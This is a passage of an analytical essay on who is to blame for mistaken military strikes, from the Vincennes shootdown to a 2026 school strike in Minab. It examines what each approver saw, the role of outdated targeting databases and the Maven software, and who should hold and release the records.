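The tapes are a system log, though, and don't show what Rogers saw. The large screens in front of him showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude. Smaller displays in the same room showed the correct altitude as a number, but Rogers relied on what his crew called out, and the altitude he heard was wrong. He had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

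Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. But Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, found no culpable conduct on the ship, given what the crew believed and how little time they had, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) instead attributes the shooting mainly to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's conclusions, because Aegis displayed the airliner with a fighter icon. This is hard to reconcile with Fogarty's findings, in which the machine's measurements were right and the misidentification began with a crewman's report. The label may have looked like the system's own conclusion once it was on the screen. A display record would be more useful if it also noted who or what supplied each label.

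### Kunduz hospital, 2015

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour, killing at least 42 people. The intended target was a Taliban-held building several hundred metres away. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, published a redacted version of its investigation in April 2016.

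MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to the American forces, who had put the hospital on their list of protected sites. The gunship's crew did not have that list. They had taken off early for an emergency, without a full briefing, and a data link then failed in flight, so headquarters could not send them the missing information electronically.

The crew had moved away after a suspected missile attack, so when they entered the right coordinates for the target, their sensors pointed at an open field. They chose the nearest large building that fitted the description. The American ground commander who authorised the strike could not see the building and relied on what others told him.

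So far both the crew and the ground commander look like denied approvers. But shortly before firing, the crew gave their headquarters at Bagram the coordinates of the building they were about to attack, which were the hospital's. The headquarters had the list of protected sites, and nobody there noticed the match.

Without a record of that message, the headquarters could have claimed it had no way of knowing what the gunship was aiming at. The message arrived shortly before the first shot, but the attack lasted half an hour. Hospital staff began calling about ten minutes into it, and the gunship kept firing for well over ten minutes more.

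When the aircraft returned to its original position, its targeting system pointed to the correct building, but the crew stayed with the one they had already chosen. Crootof attributes the mistakes in Kunduz, and in the Kabul strike six years later, to confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous facts as support for what one already believes.

Central Command took disciplinary or administrative measures against 16 people. It found that some of them had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that none had committed a war crime, because nobody involved knew the building was a hospital. General Joseph Votel explained that the term "war crime" is usually reserved for intentional acts. The ICTY judges in the Galic case read the law more broadly and counted recklessness as wilful. Under their reading, a reviewer would also have to ask whether anyone had suspected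 that the building was protected and carried on.

### Kabul, August 2021

During the American evacuation of Kabul, a strike cell (the team controlling the drones) followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing it belonged to an Islamic State bomber. The driver actually worked for an American aid organisation. On 29 August 2021, a missile hit the car in a courtyard and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

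Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike. He had the drone video, which the strike cell had watched live, so it was much closer to a display record than the Vincennes tapes were. A child was visible in the footage about two minutes before the launch.

Said told reporters that the child was not at all obvious and that a viewer had to be looking for one to notice it. He found confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, but no violation of the law, misconduct or negligence. In December 2021 the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone.

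The video showed that at least one child was present before the launch, although the strike cell had believed there were none. Without the footage, a reviewer could not have ruled out that a child ran into the courtyard while the missile was in the air.

But Said used his own judgement to decide whether a careful officer would have noticed the child. He knew the outcome, and the hindsight experiments suggest that this would normally make the child seem easier to spot, so his view that the child was not obvious deserves some weight. A panel that did not know the outcome could have tested his view by counting the people in the courtyard.

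The finding on the child does not clearly settle whether there was negligence, because the strike cell had eight hours to test its belief about the car. Said recommended giving a separate team the job of challenging such beliefs in future, which suggests that nobody had that job in Kabul. If so, the fault may lie with whoever organised the strike cell.

CNN reported in September 2021, citing unnamed sources, that the CIA had warned of civilians in the area, possibly including children in the car, seconds before the missile hit. If the report is right, another agency had relevant evidence, but a warning that came after the launch would not show that the approver was careless. A reviewer would need the times of the observation, the warning and the launch to determine whether the CIA could have given the warning earlier.

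### The World Central Kitchen convoy, 2024

On the night of 1 April 2024 in Gaza, Israeli drones struck three cars belonging to the charity World Central Kitchen, one after another within a few minutes. The strikes killed all seven aid workers in the cars. The charity had coordinated the journey with the Israeli authorities.

The army published its findings four days later. Drone operators had seen a gunman on one of the aid trucks the cars were accompanying. After the trucks unloaded at a warehouse and the cars left, a commander wrongly assumed gunmen were inside the cars. The cars had the charity's logo on their roofs, but the drone's camera could not pick it up in the dark. An operator also thought he saw a passenger with a rifle, but the army later said it was probably a bag.

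The operators and the colonel who approved the strike had almost no chance of seeing from the video alone that the cars belonged to a charity, so they needed the coordination messages. The Associated Press reported at the time that the army found officers had failed to read messages saying the aid workers would leave the warehouse in cars rather than trucks.

The colonel's responsibility depends heavily on whether the messages "did not reach" the strike cell or its officers "did not read" them. If a message was in his inbox, he resembles Field Marshal List, who was responsible for reports he had not read. If it stopped at a headquarters above him, he is closer to Okafor, and the officer who should have passed it on bears more responsibility. A list of who received and who opened each message would show which case applies to each officer.

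The army dismissed the colonel and a major, and reprimanded three more senior commanders. It found that those who approved the strike were convinced they were attacking Hamas fighters, but had seriously breached the army's procedures. This seems right, because a sincere belief does not excuse an officer whose procedures required more evidence than he had.

Mark Binskin, a former head of the Australian Defence Force, examined the Israeli response for his government because one of the dead was Australian. In August 2024 he reported that the army had not knowingly or deliberately attacked the charity. He found that the army's controls had failed, leading to mistaken decisions and a misidentification that confirmation bias had probably made worse. His findings agree with the army's on the main points, though he depended on Israeli cooperation for much of his evidence.

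### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead. Amnesty International put the toll at 156 people, including 120 children, a figure also given in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

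The United States has given no official account of the cause. A US official told NPR in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). A formal investigation followed. The Pentagon decided to withhold its report until after the November midterm elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. On 22 November there was still no official explanation of the cause, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays an article in The Atlantic.

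Most of what follows therefore rests on unnamed people who spoke to journalists. Such people would have a motive to shift blame, an analyst to the commanders, for example, or a commander to the database. In several cases the available account is another outlet's summary of the original story, and the summaries differ in ways that affect who appears to be at fault.

The satellite images are firmer evidence. In 2013 the school and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shared a compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. One from December 2025 showed dozens of children playing in the yard, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026).

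It is unclear what the American target file called the building. In March, one person familiar with the strike said the building had been identified as a factory and was an approved target, while a second mentioned an arms depot in the same area, according to the Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Later accounts describe the target as a Revolutionary Guards naval base. The text of the database entry on 28 February would settle this, if someone saved a copy before any corrections were made.

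### The claim that commanders bypassed warnings

The entry was in the Modernized Integrated Database, which dates from the 1980s and relies on manual data entry. Specialists may designate a building as a target years in advance, and nobody necessarily looks at it again until planners consider a strike, according to an official in a Guardian report (reposted by Reader Supported News as *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*). The Pentagon is replacing the database with a newer one, MARS, but the move is reportedly years late.

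In July, CNN reported that both databases contained warnings that information on some Iranian targets was years out of date and needed checking. Three unnamed sources said senior commanders had approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of them said the commanders had done so for "expediency", to have targets ready for the start of the war, and that this had directly contributed to the mistake.

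If this is right, the commanders look careless. According to Harici, a target could go on the strike list only with a senior officer's approval, so it should be possible to identify who approved it.

But the summaries of CNN's report differ on whether that approver saw a warning. Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* says that senior officials "received messages" that the intelligence needed checking. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, writes that the alerts were built into the target-development platform and that commanders set them aside. An officer who received a message had the warning in front of him, but one who approved a list on a briefing slide may never have opened the database that contained it, even if his staff had.

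He might still have known about the problem in general. "It was obviously old info," one source told CNN. If every senior officer knew that many entries were ten years old, it matters less whether a particular flag appeared on a particular screen. But the source said this after the strike, when the age of the information had become the most important fact about it, so the statement is especially prone to hindsight bias.

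### The claim that an analyst's note never arrived

In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a separate digital system. Zee News, citing officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation, reports that this system was not connected to the targeting database, so the observation never reached the people preparing the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes the missed note and the disconnected systems as the two central failures investigators found.

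This is almost exactly Okafor's situation. The organisation held the evidence for nearly seven years, but the approver could not see it, so on this claim the commanders look like denied approvers. The Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives some support to that reading. It points out that reviewers who had only outdated information and did not compare new satellite images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target.

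Senator Tim Kaine described the same note differently in a 24 July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, writing that the analyst's concerns "were not heeded" and that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target (Kaine, 2026). The wording suggests that someone received the concerns and disregarded them, but the letter is not separate evidence that anyone read the note. Kaine was relying on public reporting, and he also asked Hegseth what procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns.

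His remark about revalidation seems to conflict with the warning, because an entry that staff had recently revalidated should not have been marked as needing a check. Both could be true if staff had renewed one part of the entry, such as the coordinates, without reconsidering what the building was for. Zee News similarly reports that the building came up for review again in later years without anyone updating the main database. An approver who saw "revalidated 2024" would have been reassured, although the file should have worried him. The history of the entry would show who had reviewed it, when, and which parts they had confirmed.

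### How both claims can be true

The flag in the database reportedly warned that the information was old, and the analyst's note recorded how the site had changed. The commanders may have been careless about the flag but not been given the note. A commander could have seen the flag and still not known that there was a school.

But by the reasoning in List's case, an out-of-date warning is a reason to ask for newer information. In Minab, a fresh satellite image would probably have shown the commanders the school without the missing note, since the playground had been visible from above for years. If an officer saw the flag and had time to order a new check, his lack of access to the note is a poor defence.

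Whether there was time to check the flagged targets depends partly on how many there were. Suppose the opening list had 1,000 targets and an analyst needed 20 minutes to compare old and new images of each. Checking 50 flagged targets would have taken about 17 hours of work, which is very little for a large headquarters. Checking 900 would have taken 300 hours, or ten hours each for 30 analysts. That would still have been feasible, since the attackers chose when the war would start, unless those analysts were needed elsewhere.

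The analysts reportedly had thousands of targets to update, and they began with mobile ones and those that directly threatened American forces. They left fixed buildings for later, so nobody checked the base next to the school. This order was reasonable if the aim was to protect American forces and hit targets that might move. But strikes on fixed buildings could have waited a week, and the commanders could have left the unchecked buildings off the first day's list.

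The number of flags also affects what a commander could have learned from each one. If 90% of entries had the same warning, he could not have used it to pick out the school, and may have stopped noticing it. But he would have known that most of his list was out of date. If he approved the whole list anyway, reviewers should judge that as a single decision about thousands of people's safety, not as 900 separate lapses of attention.

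### What staff expected of Maven

Officials familiar with the investigation also told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to identify old or conflicting intelligence, according to Zee News. Maven did not do so before the Minab strike.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the software as a product of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. The data company Palantir became the project's main industry partner after Google withdrew. Planners can use the software to generate target lists from the database, including with AI tools such as Anthropic's Claude. They can also sort the lists by measures such as distance or the probability of destruction, but neither would reveal that an entry was out of date. The Decoder, drawing on earlier reports, states that Claude suggested roughly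 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these accounts establishes that Claude put the school on the list.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing indicated that its software was at fault. Zee News also found no evidence that Maven had malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school. Palantir has reportedly since developed tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it.

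Palantir's reply is a good answer to the charge that Maven broke down, but a weaker one to the question of what users had reason to believe. If Maven had no check for old intelligence, the lack of a warning meant nothing, but a staff officer who thought it had one would have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the target was sound. He might have been careless if the manual warned him that the software did not check dates, but much less so if his instructors had told him that it did. The later tools show that an automatic check was possible, but not that Palantir had promised one.

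Maven may also have copied each target's name, position and type from the database, but not the warning that the entry was out of date. The warning would then have been in the database but not on the list staff saw, and CNN's sources and Bloomberg's officials would both be right. No published account establishes whether this happened. A saved copy of the Maven screen would show whether the warning appeared.

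### The record that would decide for each approver

A cruise missile strike on a target from a prepared list involves several decisions, and the evidence that would clear one person might count against another. The roles in this table are based on the published accounts and the American targeting rules. The Pentagon has not named the people who filled these roles.

| Person | Careless if | Denied if | Record that would decide |
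|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who later reviewed the entry | he could open the 2019 note or had newer images, and renewed the entry anyway | his account could not open the other system and he received no new images | the entry's history, the access settings for both systems, and a log of the images he opened |
| Senior officer who approved the target for the list | the flag was on his screen or in a message to him, and he had time to order a check | he received a list without the flags and nobody told him about them | a copy of the screen or slide he approved from, and the messages sent to him, with the times he opened them |
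| Central Command staff who prepared the list in Maven | Maven showed the age of the intelligence, or their training made clear that it did not check it | Maven dropped the flag and their training said it would catch old intelligence | the Maven screen, the software version and the training material |
| Commander who ordered the strike | the briefing mentioned that some targets were unchecked | the briefing presented all of them as verified | the briefing as given that day, and any recording or minutes |
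| Crew who launched the missiles | somebody warned them about the school, or their orders required a check they skipped | they received only coordinates and a time | the launch order and messages to the ship |

The most useful record for the senior officer at the centre of CNN's report is the copy of the material he based his approval on. The database can show that a flag existed, but it would look the same whether he had read the flag or signed someone else's summary. The 2019 note doesn't show which happened either, because he could have done either without seeing the note.

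The formal investigation was to include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike. Interviews can establish what a screen recording would not, such as whether a colleague mentioned the flags aloud. But the crew of the Vincennes gave their accounts within weeks, and several were wrong about the altitude. An officer who remembers that "we all knew the data was old", or that "nobody told us", may also be wrong, and investigators need the saved screens and messages to check that memory.

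Another review could have helped to establish what evidence the organisation held. After a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually examines all relevant satellite images and other intelligence in the third stage of battle damage assessment. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* reported that, according to CNN's sources, nobody had ordered this stage as of early July. One source said that the review would not have determined fault by itself but could have served as evidence. A US official replied that the formal investigation was meant to replace it. That could be reasonable if the investigators examined the same material.

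### Fault above the approvers

The official also told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. If so, a finding about one commander would explain only part of what happened. People were also responsible for the delay in replacing the database and for leaving the analyst's system unconnected to it.

Hegseth had also cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one before the war, according to CNN's sources. Nobody on the team had examined the Minab site before the strike, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*. Mehr is Iranian and has an obvious interest in the case, but the claim is plausible, since one person could hardly have reviewed thousands of targets. Crootof had already argued in April that the cuts mattered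 more than whether the military had used AI. A reviewer could not learn from records of the cuts whether a larger team would have found the school, but a list of the sites the team had checked in earlier operations would give some idea.

Mehr also reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the attack and that it was a war crime. Mehr adds that Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth in November. They accuse him of dismantling rules meant to limit civilian casualties, and cite Minab as a result. Which officer saw the flag does not affect whether the state was responsible or whether Hegseth weakened its safeguards.

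### The five cases compared

Punishment in the four completed cases depended on more than how much evidence reached the approver. Rogers had access to the correct altitude and kept his command, while the Israeli colonel, who could not have recognised the charity's cars from the video, lost his post. The difference can still be fair, because Rogers had under four minutes and the colonel broke procedures that would have made him wait. To defend such a difference, a reviewer needs evidence of the time available, the orders and the messages, as well as what was on the screen.

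| Case | What was recorded | What the approver was shown or told | What the organisation held elsewhere | What reviewers concluded about fault | What a record settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | radar data on the ship's tapes | the aircraft's position on a large screen, and a false spoken report that it was descending | the correct altitude, on smaller displays in the same room | errors under stress, no culpable conduct, nobody disciplined | the airliner was climbing, whatever the crew remembered |
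| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | messages between the gunship and headquarters, and the aircraft's position | a description of a building the ground commander could not see | the hospital's coordinates, on a list of protected sites | breaches of the rules and of the law of armed conflict, no war crime, 16 people disciplined | headquarters received coordinates that matched the hospital's |
| Kabul, 2021 | drone video | live video in which a child was visible about two minutes before launch | possibly a CIA warning, which came too late (unnamed sources) | confirmation bias and poor communication, no misconduct or negligence | the child was in view before the launch |
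| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | drone video and coordination messages | cars at night, with logos the camera could not pick up | the charity's travel plans | serious breaches of procedure, two officers dismissed and three reprimanded | the army had information about the cars that the strike cell did not use |
| Minab school, 2026 | database warnings and an analyst's 2019 note (both from unnamed sources) | not established | the 2019 note, and satellite images showing a school | no published official finding by 22 November 2026 | the images show that the school had been separate from the base for years; no public record shows what the approvers saw |

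## Who keeps the records and who can see them

The screens and messages that would settle the Minab case may well still exist, but the Pentagon holds them, and they might implicate its own commanders. The armed force whose officer approved a strike normally stores the file, chooses the investigator and decides what to publish. It can alter or lose the file, or withhold all or part of it.

### The Baghuz strike log

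On 18 March 2019, during the last battle against Islamic State in Syria, an American jet bombed a crowd near the town of Baghuz. About 70 people were killed, according to an initial assessment cited by Common Dreams (2022). US Central Command first publicly acknowledged the strikes in November 2021, after the New York Times sent it the findings of a long investigation (Just Security, *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike*).

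The Times reported that analysts at an air operations centre in Qatar were watching women and children on a high-definition drone feed when the bombs fell. One asked in a secure chat who had dropped the bombs. An Air Force lawyer at the centre, Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, ordered the aircrews to preserve their video and reported a possible war crime. He later wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee that a unit had made false entries in its strike log to cover up what had happened. The Times also reported that coalition forces had bulldozed the site and, in a passage quoted by Israel National News, wrote that "at nearly every step, the military made moves that concealed the catastrophic strike."

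The defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked General Michael Garrett to review the case, and the Pentagon published a summary in May 2022. Garrett rejected the most serious allegations, finding no violation of the rules of engagement or the laws of war, no cover-up, and "no malicious or wrongful intent" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action*). He also agreed with an earlier decision that a complaint to the inspector general's hotline in August 2019 was unsubstantiated. According to the U.S. Army summary, some of the complaint's assertions lacked evidence or rested on inaccurate or false information.

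He accepted that units had failed to follow policy, that reports had been late, and that the guidance on civilian casualties should be clearer. But he saw no inherent conflict in the way the military investigates such cases.

Eugene Tate, a former evaluator in the inspector general's office who had tried to investigate the strike, disputed even the finding that the reporting was late. He said the people who had worked on the case believed there had been no reporting at all. He also claimed to have seen senior officials trying to bury reports of the bombing, according to *US Military Clears Itself of Blame in Syria Strike* (2022).

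Garrett's sentence dismissing the complaint does not identify the false assertions, so readers cannot tell from it whether he checked the disputed log entries or what he compared them with. Shiel writes in *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation* that the published summary was only two pages long. CIVIC (2022), a group that works to protect civilians in war, called for the full review, but the public still has only two officers' conflicting accounts of the log.

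The finding about the commander is just as hard to check. The review concluded that he acted on inaccurate information "through no fault of his own" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2022). It blamed Kurdish-led fighters for relaying faulty information when they asked for air support (Al-Monitor, *Pentagon inquiry finds no fault 2019 Syria strike killed civilians*, 2022). Garrett in effect classed the commander as a denied approver, and may have been right, because the analysts who saw the women and children were in Qatar and the commander may not have had their feed. To test this, an outsider would need the fighters' messages and a list of the video feeds the commander could open, which would be hard to fit in two pages.

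A second record held by another organisation is better protection than sealing the log with a hash, which would not have helped if the entries were false from the start. Suppose a unit's log reads "14:05, no civilians seen", while the drone crew's chat, stored by another command, contains "women and children by the river" at 14:03. Anyone who wanted to hide the contradiction would have to tamper with the files of two organisations. A second copy also protects against ordinary loss. A Dutch commission investigating the 2015 bombing of Hawija in Iraq was told that the video of the attack no longer existed. Shortly after the commission published its report in 2025, the defence ministry found a copy at an air base.

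Preservation should also be automatic. The Baghuz aircrews received an order to keep their video because a lawyer happened to be in the operations centre and objected. An armed force could suspend all deletion as soon as anyone alleges civilian harm, and send copies outside the unit the same day.

### The unreleased Minab report

By mid-October 2026, the Pentagon's report on the Minab school strike had been nearly complete for several months, according to officials quoted in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told some staff that they planned to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, though nobody had made a final decision on the date.

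The Pentagon answered that the investigation was ongoing and that it had "no updates to announce at this time". It had given nearly the same answer in July, when more than two dozen senators asked for the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

The answer could be true. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school stood on an active missile base. Investigators sometimes find new evidence late. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, the release date depended at least partly on an election.

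Both chambers of Congress tried to force the release of the report through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy, but their provisions work very differently.

| | House version | Senate committee's version |
|---|---|---|
| What the Pentagon must hand over | the final report on Minab | the investigations of Minab and three 2025 strikes in Yemen, with supporting documents |
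| Who receives it | the House Armed Services Committee | the Senate Armed Services Committee |
| Deadline | 30 days after completion | none |
| Penalty for delay | none reported | Hegseth's travel funding falls to no more than 25% until the material arrives |

The House deadline is weak because it starts only when the report is complete, and the Pentagon could avoid it indefinitely by calling the report "ongoing". The Senate provision, described in Defense News' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026), penalizes every month of delay with cuts to the secretary's travel, whatever the Pentagon calls the investigation. It also asks for supporting documents, which might include the messages and screens that a final report only paraphrases. However, a secretary could accept the travel cuts and still not deliver the report.

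Neither provision had become law by late November. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but the Senate has not debated its own since an attempt to start failed on 14 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, and *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026) reported on 28 November that the talks were continuing. If Congress does not enact a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire.

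On that date the Democrats take control of both chambers, which may matter more than the bill. The members who wrote to Hegseth in July and October were in the minority and could only ask, but from January their party will chair the committees and can issue subpoenas. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, has promised more public testimony from senior officials and a new subcommittee for investigations.

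The committees could also ask the companies that built the software for their logs, if they kept any. But President Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House of such requests from Congress and work with it on handling them, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. The White House would therefore know about a request for a vendor's logs and could try to influence the answer.

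A better deadline would run from the day of the strike. For example, the Pentagon might have 90 days to give the committees an interim report listing the records it had preserved and who held them. The investigation could then take as long as necessary, and nobody could lose the files unnoticed in the meantime.

### Releasing the click but not the database

Withholding everything at least makes people suspicious. A partial release can do more harm to the approver because it looks like openness.

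Suppose reporters discover that Lieutenant Okafor's strike killed two families. His headquarters promises transparency and releases the log entry, his name and a 15-second recording of his screen. Viewers see a picture of a house, a score of 91 and an officer clicking "approve". The headquarters does not release the analysts' database, which contains the note about the families, or the settings that denied Okafor access to that database.

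The released material is all genuine, but it doesn't suggest that a note existed, so Okafor looks like an officer who glanced at a house and had it bombed. He can say that he saw no warning, but a careless officer would say the same, and he can't point to the note because he has never heard of it.

This can happen without anyone intending to blame him. A picture of a house and a button is probably among the least secret items in the file, while the analysts' database contains informants' reports and intelligence from allies. An official who carefully followed the classification rules could release the picture and withhold the database. The people advising on what is safe to publish may also be the ones who left the databases unconnected, which makes this outcome more likely.

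Releasing only part of the record can also protect an approver. If the headquarters announced only that the note had been in a closed database, nobody would learn that the picture on Okafor's screen was five weeks old and that he hadn't asked for a newer one.

Actual releases have been selective in both of these ways. After the first American attack on a suspected drug boat, on 2 September 2025, President Trump posted a short video of it. The clip did not include a second strike, which killed survivors. The Senate committee's defence bill also seeks the unedited video of the boat strikes.

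The Army's report on the Iranian drone that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March 2026 concerns a failed defence rather than an approval, but the problem with the records is similar. The report concludes that the military made "every effort" to prevent casualties. More than 50 of its nearly 400 pages are blank, and some of the soldiers' sworn statements in it conflict with that conclusion, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The dead soldiers' families can see the conflict because the Army gave them the statements as well as the conclusion, and they might never have learned of it from a two-page summary like the one on Baghuz.

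In American courts, if one side introduces part of a document, the other can insist on any further part that should in fairness be considered with it. Armed forces could adopt a similar rule for approvals. Nobody could publish a record of an approver's screen, or use it to discipline the approver, unless an independent reviewer also received the evidence the organisation held, the access settings and the list of what the approver opened. If the database is too secret for the public, the reviewer can read it in private and publish one sentence, such as "the organisation held a warning that this officer could not see".

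An index would help enforce the rule. On the day of the strike, the headquarters would give an outsider a list of the files in the case, without their contents. If it later released two of nine files, the outsider would know that seven were missing. But the headquarters could leave the analysts' database off the list, so the index should follow a standard form with a line for every intelligence source, including those not connected to the targeting software.

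### The arguments for secrecy and for access

The case for secrecy is stronger for approval records than for most military files. A display record reveals what the sensors can detect, what the software overlooks, and perhaps which warnings lead officers to withhold approval. If an enemy learned that the warning "possible civilian occupants" nearly always prevents a strike, it would have a reason to move its weapons into occupied houses, endangering more families.

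The Minab file is also sensitive because the war with Iran is not over. If the Pentagon published which entries in its target database were out of date, Iran would learn which of its moves the Americans had missed. Allies might stop sharing intelligence that could end up in a public report, and officers whose names came out could face revenge. Witnesses may speak more freely if they don't expect their statements to become public.

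Hegseth used a weaker argument on 10 November, when the House was about to vote on impeaching him. He claimed that the resolution would show enemies that the United States punishes its own people for "successfully executing lawful military operations", according to The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026). This assumes the operations were lawful, which is one of the questions the records should help to answer.

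The good arguments for secrecy justify delaying publication and restricting who reads the file, but not letting the organisation under investigation decide alone what is secret. The senators who wrote in July asked only for an unclassified account.

In 1948 an American B-29 crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to produce its accident report, claiming that disclosing it would endanger national security. In 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the claim without reading the report. Decades later, one engineer's daughter read the declassified report and found that it described an engine fire and poor maintenance, and contained very little about the secret equipment. Courts refused to reopen the case, partly because details of how the bomber worked might have been sensitive at the time. That may be true, but a judge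 who had read the report in 1953 could have told the widows about the maintenance and kept the rest secret.

The best argument for access is that the organisation has little reason to look for evidence that would clear Okafor. If he takes the blame, nobody has to explain why the databases were not connected. Okafor and the victims' families have strong reason to look but no access. Access would also prevent deaths if the same fault recurs. Tate asked why nobody had acted if the military kept making the same mistakes for years, and outsiders can answer that only by comparing files.

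### Six possible custodians

The table uses American bodies as examples where they exist. Other countries' rules differ, and no treaty body of the kind in the last row exists yet.

| Who holds or obtains the records | Who can compel production | What stays secret | Can the approver use them in self-defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit itself | its commander and his superiors | everything they choose not to release | only with their permission |
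| A military inspector | the inspector, unless the defense secretary blocks the inquiry | classified parts, sometimes the whole report | he can give evidence, but has no general right to the file |
| A legislature | a committee, normally through its majority | classified parts, which members read in private | as a witness or whistleblower, if the committee is interested |
| A court | the judge | classified details, which a summary may replace | yes, but usually only after someone charges him |
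| An accident investigator | the investigator, by subpoena | some recordings and confidential statements | the findings may clear him, but he may be unable to quote the evidence |
| A treaty body holding only hashes | the treaty body, as far as the treaty obliges the state | everything except the hashes and times | he can prove that a copy is genuine, if he has one |

Leaving the only copy with the unit is the worst of these arrangements, because even if everyone in the unit is honest, nobody outside it can confirm that.

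An inspector is more independent, but how independent depends on who can halt his inquiries or dismiss him. The Pentagon's inspector general has broad access to its files, but the defense secretary can halt an inquiry into certain sensitive matters, such as operational plans, on national security grounds. The secretary must explain that decision to Congress. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025.

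An inquiry's purpose can limit it as much as its powers do. A US official said the Army's Kuwait investigation was meant to establish the facts, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach, according to WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, wounded in the drone attack, wants an outside investigation because the military "investigating itself just isn't really working".

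Ramsbottom sent his complaint to the Armed Services Committees of both chambers, as CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports. Korsak had also written to the Senate committee about Baghuz. A legislature is a natural place to go when the chain of command doesn't listen, and its members can read classified files. But committees choose their cases for political reasons. A majority may not want to see the records of a defense secretary it supports, and may have little interest in clearing a lieutenant if it opposes the secretary.

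The approver has the strongest rights in court. In an American court-martial, the defence can demand relevant evidence, and the government may offer a summary in place of a secret document. If the judge finds the summary inadequate and the government still refuses to disclose more, the judge can dismiss the charge. If a summary of the analyst's note were found inadequate, the headquarters would have to choose between revealing more of the note and giving up its case against Okafor.

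But few approvers reach a court. Nobody faced charges after the strikes in Kabul and Baghuz, and within days of the World Central Kitchen strike the Israeli army dismissed the colonel who had approved it. An officer who loses his post or his promotion needs access to the file just as much as one who faces prison. Armed forces could apply the court-martial's rule on access to disciplinary cases too, with a security-cleared lawyer reading whatever the officer may not see.

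Accident investigators are better at finding out why the databases were not connected. The National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records, and litigants can't use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. It does not investigate airstrikes, and no country seems to have a permanent independent body that does. The US Air Force's system for investigating serious crashes is a partial model for one. Safety investigators look for causes and promise some witnesses confidentiality, while a separate legal inquiry can produce a report for release, and both inquiries can use the flight data.

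If a strike investigator worked this way, all four approval records would go to both inquiries, and only the statements would stay protected. An analyst might admit in confidence that she had known for a year that officers like Okafor could not read her notes. Okafor could not quote her admission, which is unfair to him, but his lawyer could still read the access settings in the file.

Giving a treaty body only hashes protects secrets best, but it is also the least help to the approver, because the body can't tell anybody what is in a file the state withholds. The console could make hashes more useful to approvers with a small change, by giving Okafor a receipt with the hash of his own approval record, covering both his screen and his access settings. The receipt would reveal nothing to an enemy if he lost it. If his headquarters later gave an inquiry an edited recording, or access settings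 altered to make it look as if he could have read the note, the record would not match the hash on his receipt.
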